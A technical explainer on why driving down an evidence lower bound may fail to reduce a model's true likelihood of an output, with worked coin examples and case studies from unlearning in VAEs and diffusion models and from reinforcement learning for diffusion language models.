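# Why driving down a lower bound on likelihood may not suppress a behavior

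## What a bound guarantees when it is raised and when it is lowered

A lower bound on a quantity never exceeds it, and an upper bound never falls below it. Machine learning uses bounds because some important quantities, such as the probability that a model produces a given output, would take far too long to compute. Engineers instead train the model on a bound, which serves as a surrogate objective, meaning that training optimizes it in place of the quantity itself.

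Training on a lower bound usually works well, because most training tries to raise a probability, and the true probability is always at least as high as the bound. But researchers also train models to stop doing things, such as drawing a class of images, giving a bad answer or reciting a memorized fact. Here, a behavior means the full set of outputs that a model should stop producing, in every wording or form. Some methods try to suppress a behavior by pushing down a lower bound on its probability. This doesn't guarantee that the behavior becomes less likely, because the true probability can stay unchanged while the gap between it and the bound grows.

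### Likelihood, hidden variables and the ELBO

A generative model assigns a probability p(x), called the likelihood, to every possible output x, such as a sentence or an image. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, because the probabilities of many examples multiply while their logarithms add. (All logarithms here are natural, and a smaller probability has a more negative logarithm.) Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible.

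Many models produce x in two stages. They first draw a latent variable z, a hidden choice that never appears in the data, and then draw x given z. The probability of x is a sum over every hidden choice:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summed over all z

The sum has two terms with one hidden coin, but mⁿ terms with n hidden variables of m values each (Jeffares and Liu, 2025, *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*). Fifty variables of ten values would therefore need 10⁵⁰ evaluations for a single x. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution over hidden choices given the output, is hard to compute for the same reason. It equals p(x, z) / p(x), and the joint probability p(x, z) = p(z) p(x|z) is easy to compute, so knowing either p(x) or the posterior would be enough to compute the other. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that both are intractable in deep models.

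The way round is to bring in a helper. Let q(z) be any distribution over the hidden choices that is easy to compute. In practice a second neural network, the encoder, usually supplies it. Rearrange the rule above to get p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), take logarithms, and average both sides over values of z drawn from q. The left side does not depend on z, so the averaging leaves it alone:

log p(x) = E_q[ log ( p(x, z) / p(z|x) ) ]

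Now multiply and divide by q(z) inside the logarithm, and split the result into two terms:

log p(x) = E_q[ log ( p(x, z) / q(z) ) ] + E_q[ log ( q(z) / p(z|x) ) ]

Nothing in the first term is intractable. It is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is another name for p(x)). The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So

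log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

and the ELBO can never exceed the log-likelihood. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, reach the same bound faster through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The longer route is worth the trouble because it gives the gap between bound and truth exactly: the gap is the KL term. When q equals the posterior the gap is zero, and the bound is tight.

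The gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood can be large in working models, even when training has pushed the ELBO up. *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in such a model, a language model that writes text in blocks of four positions and fills each block in random order. The hidden variable is the order, and four positions have only 24 orders, so the full sum is feasible. The paper reports perplexity, the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word), where lower is better. On held-out web text, the exact perplexity was 18.46, while the ELBO gave 21.36. The difference is about 0.146 per token in log-likelihood, so over a typical passage of 100 tokens the ELBO would understate the probability by a factor of roughly two million.

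### The direction rule

Let L be a lower bound on the true quantity f, so that L ≤ f. If training raises L to some value, f must be at least that value. If training lowers L, f may fall, stay the same or even rise. For an upper bound U ≥ f, lowering U to some value guarantees that f is at most that value, while raising U guarantees nothing about how f changes.

The gap turns this rule into arithmetic. Since f = L + gap,

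change in f = change in L + change in gap

Suppose the lower bound L falls by 3. Then f falls only if the gap between f and L grows by less than 3. If the gap grows by exactly 3, f stays the same, and if it grows by more, f rises. Knowing L alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

Even raising a lower bound guarantees an increase in f only once the bound passes f's old value. This happens at once if the bound starts out tight and may never happen if the gap is wide. But the gap does no damage in upward training. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* describes raising the ELBO as either improving the log-likelihood or moving q closer to the posterior, and both are useful. Lowering the ELBO can likewise either reduce the log-likelihood or move q further from the posterior, but only the first suppresses the behavior.

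Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016) warned in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* that choosing between models by the ELBO alone is inappropriate, because the bound may be tighter for one model than for another. Its tightness may also differ between a model before suppression training and the same model afterwards.

### A hidden coin

In a simple example, a model has one hidden coin z, which lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, and the helper stays at q = (½, ½) throughout. Someone wants to suppress an output x. Before training, the model produces x with probability 0.4 whichever way the coin lands, so the posterior is also (½, ½) and the bound is tight. Training changes the probability of x to 0.8 if the coin lands heads and 0.0001 if it lands tails.

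| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of x after heads | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability of x after tails | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| p(x) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| log p(x) | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| ELBO | −0.916 | −4.717 |
| Gap | 0 | 3.801 |
| Upper bound, ½ log E[p(x given z)²] | −0.916 | −0.570 |

With this q, the ELBO is the plain average of two logarithms. After training, these are log 0.8 = −0.223 and log 0.0001 = −9.210, which average to −4.717. The log-likelihood is instead the logarithm of the average probability, which is still 0.40. Anyone watching the ELBO would think that x had become about 45 times rarer, because the ELBO would also be −4.717 if x really were that rare, with a probability of 0.0089 on both sides of the coin. As the tails probability goes to zero, the ELBO goes to minus infinity, but p(x) never drops below 0.4.

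The upper bound in the last row is the CUBO, introduced by Dieng and colleagues. Squaring gives more weight to the larger probability, whereas the smaller one dominated the logarithm in the ELBO. Here the CUBO rises from −0.916 to −0.570. This rise does not prove that p(x) stayed high, but it does show that training has not guaranteed a fall in p(x), a failure that the ELBO hid. Training that lowered the CUBO would lower the maximum possible value of p(x). To bring the bound down to log 0.1, the average of the squares would have to be 0.01, so p(x) could not exceed 0.1 and neither side of the coin could keep a probability above about 0.14.

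An upper bound may stop being one when it is estimated from samples. Real models have too many hidden choices to average over exactly, so training estimates the average from a few samples, and the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. A lower bound is still a lower bound on average, because the error only lowers it further, but the same error can push an upper bound below the true log-likelihood. In the coin example, the worst case is drawing a single z. The estimate of ½ log E[p(x|z)²] is then just log p(x|z), whose average over many draws is −4.717, the same as the ELBO.

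Dieng and colleagues get around this by minimizing the exponential of the bound, which has no outer logarithm and which samples can estimate without bias. Ivanov and colleagues replace the logarithm with a straight line that touches it at one point. For any positive reference value ψ,

log p(x) ≤ log ψ + ( p(x) − ψ ) / ψ

The right side is linear in p(x), so the sampled version is still an upper bound on average. With ψ = 0.4, the bound gives −0.916 for the coin after training, which is very close to the true value. An upper bound on log-likelihood should give a perplexity no higher than the exact one, which was 18.46 for the language model. Two older estimators gave 18.55 and 18.76, which are too high, while the tangent bound gave 17.74. The tangent bound's main use so far is in evaluating diffusion models for text, for which other researchers have also proposed evidence upper bounds.

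Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, built the direction rule into a training objective. Their anomaly detector should give normal data a high likelihood and a handful of known anomalies a low one, so they raise the ELBO, a lower bound, on the normal data and lower the CUBO, an upper bound, on the anomalies. Both steps are sound in theory. In practice, they found training more stable when the CUBO term updated only the encoder, q. But p(x) depends on the decoder, the network that turns z into x, and not on q, so that update cannot by itself make an anomaly less likely under the model. It does change the ELBO, which the detector uses as its score, and that may be enough for detection, but it would not be enough for suppression.

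### Quantities that are a maximum over helpers

For a fixed model, the log-likelihood is the largest ELBO that any q can reach:

log p(x) = max over q of ELBO(q)

Any particular q gives at most the maximum over all q, which is another way to see why the ELBO is a lower bound. Many quantities in AI safety are also maxima. The worst behavior an attacker can provoke from a model is a maximum over attacks, so any particular set of test attacks gives a lower bound on it. How much a model's internal representation reveals about a person's sex or race is a maximum over decoders (programs that try to predict the attribute from the representation), so the success of any one decoder gives a lower bound. Something similar holds when the behavior is a set of wordings, since the probability of one wording never exceeds that of the whole set. Training a model until one attack or decoder fails lowers the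 bound but doesn't necessarily lower the maximum.

Researchers met this problem early in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell apart from real data. The generator is trained to reduce the distance between real and generated data, but the standard measures of that distance are maxima over discriminators, so the current discriminator gives only a lower bound. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) observes that progress on this objective can mean that the true distance has shrunk or, "more problematically", that the bound has become looser. The paper adds that training with this objective converges slowly in practice and that few people use it. It also explains that the problem disappears if the discriminator trains to completion before every generator step,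 because the generator then minimizes a true distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants.

### Tightening the bound before each downward step

The general remedy is to re-optimize the helper until the bound is tight, lower the bound by a small step, and repeat. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a family of GANs this way, with the discriminator first raising the bound to tighten it and the generator then lowering it. Energy-based models, which define probabilities only up to an unknown constant, need the same procedure with the directions reversed. *No MCMC for me* (2020) writes the logarithm of that constant as a maximum over a helper q. The constant enters the log-likelihood with a minus sign, so an imperfect q gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood. Training raises this bound, but raising an upper bound, like lowering a lower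 bound, does not guarantee that the likelihood moves with it. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) describes fitting q first, which brings the upper bound down close to the true log-likelihood, and only then raising the bound.

The size of the step matters, and the reason comes out of a much older algorithm. Expectation–maximization, or EM, trains models with hidden variables by alternating between q and the model, improving one while holding the other fixed, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) sets out. *Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors* (2026) gives the short proof that EM never lowers the average log-likelihood. With q fitted to the old model and then held fixed,

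new log p(x) ≥ new ELBO ≥ old ELBO = old log p(x)

If q makes the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood before training, then raising the ELBO also raises the log-likelihood. The new log-likelihood is at least as high as the new ELBO, because the ELBO is a lower bound, and the new ELBO is higher than the old one, which equals the old log-likelihood. If training lowers the ELBO instead, the old and new log-likelihoods are both at or above the new ELBO, but this doesn't determine which of them is larger.

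The bound in the coin example was tight at the start, so tightening once before a long step is not enough. A small step that lowers a tight ELBO lowers log p(x) by nearly the same amount, because the two have the same gradient over the model's parameters where the bound is tight (*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, 2017). For example, moving the coin's two probabilities from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.41 and 0.36 lowers the ELBO by 0.040 and log p(x) by 0.038. Refitting q afterwards also works as a check, because any fall that remains after a perfect refit is a fall in log p(x). At 0.8 and 0.0001, the best q puts 99.99% of its weight on heads, and with that q the ELBO returns to −0.916.

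All this assumes that q can match the posterior. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) notes that the ELBO equals the log-likelihood when the permitted family for q contains the posterior, but that with a restricted family, such as Gaussian distributions, the gap may be substantial. A bigger encoder doesn't fix this. Lai and colleagues point out that a Gaussian q has a single peak however deep the network behind it, so it cannot match a posterior with several peaks. Suppose the coin's q could put at most 0.8 of its weight on either side. After training, the best q would give an ELBO of −2.213, and the trainer would record a fall of 1.3 in log-likelihood that never happened. For attacks and decoders, the equivalent requirement is that the search finds one close to the best that exists, and usually nobody knows whether it has.

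Letting q help lower the bound makes the problem worse. In the coin model before any training, shifting q from (½, ½) to all heads lowers the ELBO from −0.916 to −1.609 without changing the model.

*Soft-IntroVAE* (Daniel and Tamar, 2020) deliberately lowers a lower bound on likelihood, the ELBO, and it works. Its encoder raises the ELBO of real images and lowers that of generated ones, while its decoder tries to raise both. Daniel and Tamar acknowledge that lowering the bound does not imply that the likelihood of the generated images falls. They show, however, that the game between the two networks has an equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain by changing alone, where the encoder equals the true posterior and the bound is therefore tight. The model's distribution at this equilibrium balances closeness to the data against low entropy (roughly, a preference for concentrating on fewer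 outputs). The proof assumes that the networks can represent any distribution, and it limits the weight of the entropy term. The experiments did not enforce that limit and still produced good images. It helps that the method uses the lowered ELBO only to tell real images from generated ones and does not need any particular image to become unlikely.

Lowering the bound can therefore still lower p(x), even without a guarantee. Plain gradient descent on the coin's ELBO, starting from 0.4 and 0.4, would lower both probabilities together, and p(x) would fall. The probabilities end up at 0.8 and 0.0001 only if something keeps the heads probability high, which could be a second term in the training objective, added to protect the model's other abilities. Once the two probabilities have drifted apart, the ELBO with an outdated q also pushes mostly on the wrong one. Suppose each probability comes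 out of a logistic function, a common way for a neural network to produce one. At 0.8 and 0.0001, with q still at (½, ½), the gradient of the ELBO is five times as large for tails as for heads, although tails contributes only about one part in 8,000 of p(x). The gradient of the true log-likelihood would act almost entirely on heads.

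## Making an image generator forget a class

Researchers ran into the trouble with lowering a lower bound long before anyone tried to make image generators forget. A Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative model, is a network of on-off units. The visible units v hold the data and the rest, h, are hidden. Every joint state has an energy E(v, h), and states with lower energy are more probable. The log-likelihood is a difference of two terms:

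log p(v) = log Σ exp(−E(v, h)) − log Z

The sum runs over the hidden states that could accompany v. The constant Z sums the same exponential over every combination of unit states, so that the probabilities add to one. Training therefore has two phases. One phase strengthens the connection between two units according to how often both are on while the network holds training data. The other phase weakens it according to how often both are on while the network runs freely.

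Both sums have too many terms to compute. For the first phase, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, replaced the posterior over hidden units with a simpler distribution, which amounts to ordinary ELBO training. They estimated the second phase from samples of the running network. They warned against using a variational approximation there because the minus sign would make learning "maximize the divergence between the approximating and true distributions". As in the energy-based models described earlier, a variational approximation to log Z is a lower bound, and this phase of training would push it down.

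In *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012) describe attempts going back to 1987 to use the simple approximation for the free-running distribution. These attempts worked poorly, for reasons nobody understood at the time. Salakhutdinov and Hinton suggest that the minus sign is the probable cause, but they also point out that the approximation treats the units as independent, so it cannot represent a free-running distribution with many separate peaks. The sign may therefore not be the whole explanation.

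### Selective Amnesia

The same minus sign also appears in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces or reveals chosen material. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) sought a method for any generator that is trained on the ELBO and produces images according to a label or prompt c. Such generators include variational autoencoders (VAEs), which pair an encoder with a decoder, and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps.

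Call the data to forget D_f, the data to keep D_r, and the model's parameters θ. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_r) = −log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + constant

The left side measures how plausible the parameters are given only the data to keep. Heng and Soh approximate the second term on the right with a penalty for moving away from the original parameters θ*. The penalty weights each parameter by a number F that measures how strongly the ELBO depends on it. They also add a replay term, which trains the model on images of the other classes that it generated before unlearning began, so the method needs none of the original data. The quantity to maximize is then

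−E_forget[log p(x|θ, c)] − λ Σ (F/2)(θ − θ*)² + E_keep[log p(x|θ, c)]

Neither log-likelihood is computable, so the obvious move is to put the ELBO in place of both. For a VAE,

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z, c)] − KL( q(z|x, c) ‖ p(z|c) )

(*Selective Amnesia* mistakenly prints a plus sign before the KL term.) Replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO is harmless in the replay term, where training raises the ELBO. But training lowers the ELBO in the first term, and Heng and Soh point out that this need not lower the log-likelihood. They tried to make a VAE trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, forget the digit 0 this way. It still drew 0s, and the other digits became much worse despite the replay term.

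The evidence for this failure is a set of sample images. Heng and Soh report neither the ELBO nor the log-likelihood for the run, so it is a guess that the ELBO fell because the gap between the two widened. But this could easily happen in a VAE. Since p(x) does not depend on the encoder, training can lower the ELBO without changing p(x) by making the encoder send the 0s to hidden codes that the model almost never samples. Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019), in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, do something like this on purpose, to detect anomalies. For small grayscale images, they train the encoder to send unwanted images toward a Gaussian centered 8 units from the usual one in each of ten dimensions. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is ½ × 10 × 8² = 320, so an encoder that did this perfectly would lower the ELBO by 320 through the KL term alone. The extra loss does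 not directly affect the decoder, which could still generate 0s.

The damage to the other digits probably has a simpler cause. An ELBO can fall without limit, so a term that rewards lowering it can eventually outweigh any finite term that protects the rest of the model.

### Raising the ELBO on a substitute

Heng and Soh fix this by reversing the direction of the first term. For the label "0", they choose a substitute distribution s, such as images made of random pixels, and train the model to draw from s when given that label. Training now raises the ELBO in every term that contains it. The model forgets the 0s because the probabilities of all images under one label must add up to one, so any probability the substitute images gain must come from other images.

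Their Theorem 1 is meant to guarantee this. It assumes that the original model θ* reproduces the data exactly, and it defines θ_s as the parameters that maximize the average log-likelihood of the substitute images. Then

E_forget[log p(x|θ_s, c)] ≤ E_forget[log p(x|θ*, c)]

This inequality guarantees less than it seems to, because its proof uses no property of θ_s. The difference between the two sides is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. If θ* fits the forget data perfectly, no other parameters can fit it better, so the inequality holds for random parameters, for unchanged parameters and for the parameters of the failed run.

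Corollary 1 gives a more informative result by also assuming that the new model reproduces the substitute exactly. The average log-likelihood of the forget data then falls by exactly KL(data ‖ s), so the fall is larger when the substitute differs more from the class.

The average log-likelihood of a class can fall a lot while the model still often draws that class. Suppose there are only two images of a 0, one round and one slashed, and the original model draws each half the time. A substitute model gives the round one probability ½, the slashed one a probability of one in a million, and the rest to noise. The average log-likelihood falls by ½ log(500,000), or about 6.6, but the model still draws a 0 about half the time. This example uses the exact likelihood, not a bound, so the problem is that an average of logarithms is the wrong measure of how often the model draws a 0.

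A substitute with no 0s in it avoids the problem, and for such a substitute Jensen's inequality gives a more useful guarantee:

P(model draws a 0 when given the label "0") ≤ 1 − exp( −KL(s ‖ model) )

Here KL(s ‖ model) is the average of log s(x) − log p(x|θ, c) over substitute images. Replacing log p with the ELBO cannot make this average smaller, so it still gives a valid upper bound on the share of 0s, and raising the ELBO lowers that bound. A KL of 0.1 would limit 0s to 9.5% of the images. However, the bound is useful only when the fit is nearly perfect. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a shortfall of 0.01 per pixel adds up to 7.84, which raises the bound to 99.96%. The penalty and the replay term also pull the model away from θ_s. In practice, the only way to find out whether the model has forgotten is to draw samples from it.

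### Results on digits, airplanes and people

Heng and Soh generated 500 images for each forgotten label and classified them with a separate ten-class classifier. If the classifier assigned equal probability to every class, the forgotten class would get 0.10. For the diffusion models, they also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for the classes to keep, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. A lower FID is better.

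| Model and forgotten class | Probability of class, before | After | FID of other classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE on MNIST, digit 0 | 0.967 | 0.058 | – | – |
| Diffusion model on CIFAR10, airplanes | 0.979 | 0.156 | 9.67 | 9.08 |
| Diffusion model on STL10, airplanes | 0.987 | 0.019 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

The repair clearly works better than the naive run, although the CIFAR10 figures depend heavily on the settings. With a weaker penalty (λ = 1 instead of 10), the probability of an airplane was 0.700, and without replay it was 0.737. The 0.700 is odd, since a weaker pull toward the old parameters should make forgetting easier. Heng and Soh say that samples from λ = 1 and λ = 10 are hard to tell apart by eye. Some of the difference may therefore come from the classifier, which was trained on ordinary photographs and doesn't give meaningful probabilities for noise.

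They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. To forget Brad Pitt, they used images of "a middle aged man" as the substitute. Across 1,000 images from 50 prompts, the average score from a celebrity detector fell from 0.606 to 0.075, and for Angelina Jolie it fell from 0.738 to 0.077. Two rival methods reached lower scores, but one, ESD-x, produced no face in about a third of its images. Again, the average doesn't show that most faces scored close to zero while a few scored very high.

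Nudity was harder to remove. The method trained the model to draw clothed people in response to four prompt words, such as "naked". On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector counted 809 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 292 after training, while ESD-u, a variant of the same rival, left 133. Most of the prompts that still produced nudity didn't mention it but named artistic styles or figures associated with it. Training had changed what the model drew for four words, but suppressing nudity means preventing it under any prompt.

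### An upper bound on a fixed number

Three years before *Selective Amnesia*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, started from the same rule and ended up minimizing an upper bound. They work with Bayesian models, which keep a whole probability distribution over their parameters instead of one best setting. Let D be all the data, D_e the part to erase and D_r the rest. Exact unlearning divides the distribution p(θ|D) by the likelihood p(D_e|θ) and rescales the result, which gives p(θ|D_r), as if the model had never seen the erased data. When this is too hard to compute, they fit a simpler distribution q(θ) by minimizing an evidence upper bound, or EUBO:

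EUBO = E_q[log p(D_e|θ)] + KL( q ‖ p(θ|D) )

The first term rewards forgetting the erased data, and the second holds q close to what the model learned from everything. The same quantity also equals

log p(D_e | D_r) + KL( q ‖ p(θ|D_r) )

The first term is the log-probability that a model trained only on the remaining data would give to the erased data. It does not depend on q, so minimizing the EUBO can only tighten the bound, which brings q closer to p(θ|D_r).

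A thumbtack can land point up or point down, and before any throws, every probability of "up" is equally plausible. The data to keep are six ups and two downs, and the data to erase are one more up. The predicted chance of another up is 8/11, or 0.727, with all nine throws and 0.7 without the erased one. The EUBO is −0.336 when q is the distribution given all nine throws. Its minimum is log 0.7 = −0.357, reached when q is exactly the distribution given only the eight kept throws. A method that made "up" as unlikely as possible would push its probability below 0.7.

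The two methods have different aims as well as different bounds. In *Selective Amnesia*, the log-likelihood of the forget images changes with the parameters during training, and the goal is to make it low. In Bayesian unlearning, the erased data may stay quite likely if the remaining data resemble them. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, derive the Bayesian target from a rule about adding and removing information, and show that its only optimum is the distribution trained without the erased data.

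The guarantee is exact only if p(θ|D) is exact. For neural networks, we have only an approximation, and dividing it by p(D_e|θ) may give a result that cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. The fixed number under the EUBO is then minus infinity, so minimization has no lower limit. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by ignoring the erased data wherever the approximate distribution is very small, below a chosen cutoff. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a network with 50 hidden units, fitted to 300 points from a noisy sine wave. When they deleted 200 points from the middle, the outcome depended strongly on the cutoff, and one setting gave a distribution nothing like the correct one.

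### Gradient ascent on the denoising loss

Deliberately lowering the ELBO remains a standard baseline for making diffusion models forget. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image, and its squared error, suitably weighted, equals the negative ELBO plus a constant. Gradient ascent raises this error on the forget set, the examples the model is supposed to forget, which lowers their ELBO.

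Gradient ascent does make the images disappear. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a model trained on handwritten digits mixed with 1% T-shirts. The original model drew a T-shirt in 0.83% of its samples. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it drew none in 50,000. The negative log-likelihood of the T-shirts rose from 0.81 to 14.84. The paper computed this with an established procedure that does not use the ELBO, so the likelihood itself fell, not only the bound. However, the FID rose from 1.17 to 277, which means the model no longer drew proper digits either. On a model of celebrity faces, gradient ascent to forget a single photograph raised the FID from 18 to 425.

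Unlike the VAE that kept drawing 0s, a diffusion model has no encoder to train, which may explain the different results. A fixed schedule of added noise serves as q, so the ELBO can fall only if the denoiser changes. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood can still grow, but not by the easy route of changing the encoder. This baseline also had no term to protect the digits, and such a term might have kept the true probability of a T-shirt high.

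*ReTrack* itself trains the denoiser toward a new target, turning a noisy T-shirt into one of the ten most similar images in the data to keep. T-shirts also disappeared from its samples, and the FID was only 2.09. Like the substitute in *Selective Amnesia*, this target gives training an endpoint, and researchers use targets in the same way to make text models unlearn.

Another option is to stop the descent at a threshold. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) keep the model as close as possible to the original while limiting what it retains. One version of the limit sets a minimum KL divergence from the forget data to the model, which amounts to capping the average log-likelihood of those data. They note that in diffusion models the ELBO often stands in for that log-likelihood. Because the ELBO is a lower bound, using it makes the divergence look larger than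 it is, so a model can appear to meet the limit when it has not. Another version limits how probable the model's own samples are, on average, under the distribution of unwanted images. In the example of the round and slashed 0s, this average starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.25, correctly showing that half of the problem remains, but this version needs a separate model of the unwanted images.

### Whether erased concepts come back

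A concept erased by gradient ascent is also hard to bring back. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion. They then counted how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in images generated from an ordinary prompt and from an input optimized to revive it. The last column gives the accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

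| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO (searches for reviving prompts, then trains against them) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector (learns the concept more strongly, then subtracts the change) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u (retrains the denoiser) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE (repeatedly edits the layers that read the prompt) | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
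| ESD-x (retrains the layers that read the prompt) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE (edits the layers that read the prompt once) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

All seven methods seem to work with an ordinary prompt. They differ on the optimized input, and the methods that resist it best also do the most damage to the model's drawing of unrelated objects. This makes the result for gradient ascent hard to interpret, because a model that draws unrelated objects poorly will also draw the erased one poorly. Lu and colleagues also ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. The concept returned in 62% of cases for UCE, 21% for STEREO and 3% for gradient ascent.

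Most of the methods that fail here do not lower a likelihood bound. According to *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), most concept unlearning trains the denoiser to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to a harmless one. This loss has a minimum of zero, and minimizing it moves the model in the right direction, but it covers only the prompts and noisy images used in training. The model's response to other inputs that could produce the concept stays largely the same.

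In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched over the starting noise instead of the prompt. For models from nine erasure methods, they looked for noise from which each model would reproduce a given image of the erased concept. They found such noise for images of all six concepts they tried, and it was about as probable as the noise behind ordinary images. This shows that the models can still generate the concept, but not how often they would. The probability of an image also depends on how much of the space of starting noise leads to it, and they did not measure that. Their search also needed an image of the erased concept to start from.

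*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) describes a failure that doesn't require such an image. With the same prompt, a concept can seem gone under some starting noise and reappear under other noise, so a test that always uses the same noise can miss the failure. The starting noise is a hidden variable, like the coin in the earlier example, and the concept survives for some of its values. The paper proposes keeping the unlearning loss unchanged but first searching for noise that is likely to produce the concept, so that training targets the cases where the concept is still likely to appear.

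## Penalizing bad outputs in diffusion models

An unlearning method lowers the likelihood of a fixed forget set. Reinforcement learning does the same to some of the outputs the model has just produced. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of six answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.67 and the wrong ones −0.33. Training then maximizes the average over the group of

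A × log p(x)

where x is an answer and A is its advantage. For freshly sampled answers, the gradient of this average estimates the gradient of the expected reward. A negative advantage reverses the direction of training, so every below-average answer has its log-likelihood pushed down.

Most language models write from left to right, and their exact log-likelihood is a sum with one term per token. A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, called masks, and fills in a few positions at a time, in no fixed order. The order is a hidden variable, and a 256-token answer has far too many possible orders to sum over. Training therefore uses an ELBO. To estimate it, training masks a random share t of the tokens, has the model predict them, and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, weighted by 1/t. The ELBO is the average of this weighted sum over random maskings.

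### The sign of the advantage

Putting the ELBO in place of log p(x) is sound for good answers and unsound for bad ones, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it:

A × ELBO ≤ A × log p(x) when A is positive

A × ELBO ≥ A × log p(x) when A is negative

When a method uses the ELBO for both good and bad answers, training raises a lower bound on its objective for good answers but an upper bound for bad ones. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the objective itself rises. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) identifies this flaw in earlier methods for diffusion language models, such as UniGRPO.

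One workaround is to add a constant to every reward so that no advantage is negative. In simple settings this doesn't change which model is best. Wang and colleagues tried it with two training objectives on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy was 25.4% with one objective and 31.6% with the other, while their own method reached 45.5% when it ignored the bad answers. After such a shift, training raises the likelihood of nearly every answer, including wrong ones, and distinguishes between them only by how strongly it does so.

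### An upper bound for the bad answers

SPG, short for Sandwiched Policy Gradient, keeps the ELBO for answers with a positive advantage and lowers an EUBO for the rest. Its starting point is an inequality from the work of Alfréd Rényi. For any β of at least 1,

log p(x) ≤ (1/β) log E_q[ ( p(x, z) / q(z|x) )^β ]

With β = 2 this is the CUBO from the coin example. For a masked diffusion model, z is the whole history of maskings, and the expression inside the average is a product over every token and every step. That is too hard to estimate, so Wang and colleagues split it into one term per token:

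EUBO = (1/β) Σ log E[ (1/t) × π(x_i | masked text)^β ] + C

The sum runs over the tokens x_i, π is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the average is over only the maskings that hide that token. The constant C does not depend on the model's parameters, so it does not affect training.

The experiment compared four ways of treating bad answers, with everything else the same. The base model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model. The tests were GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500 (harder mathematics), and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three answer lengths.

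| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the EUBO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower a mixture of both | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

The unsound penalty adds 21.6 points on Countdown and 13.6 on Sudoku compared with no penalty. Replacing it with the EUBO adds only another 2.2 and 3.7 points, and lowers the MATH500 score by 0.7. The Countdown and Sudoku tests have 256 problems each, so an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of almost 3 points. Some of the EUBO's lead could therefore be chance.

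The choice of bound doesn't explain most of SPG's lead over earlier methods. With answers of 256 tokens, UniGRPO solved 43.0% of the Countdown problems, while SPG solved 66.0% with the plain ELBO penalty and 70.7% with the mixture. On Sudoku, the figures were 67.0%, 89.4% and 94.0%. SPG also changed the masking. LLaDA writes its answers in blocks, so SPG masks tokens at random only within one block, leaving the earlier blocks almost intact and hiding the later ones. With ordinary random masking, the EUBO version fell from 69.3% to 45.4% on Countdown.

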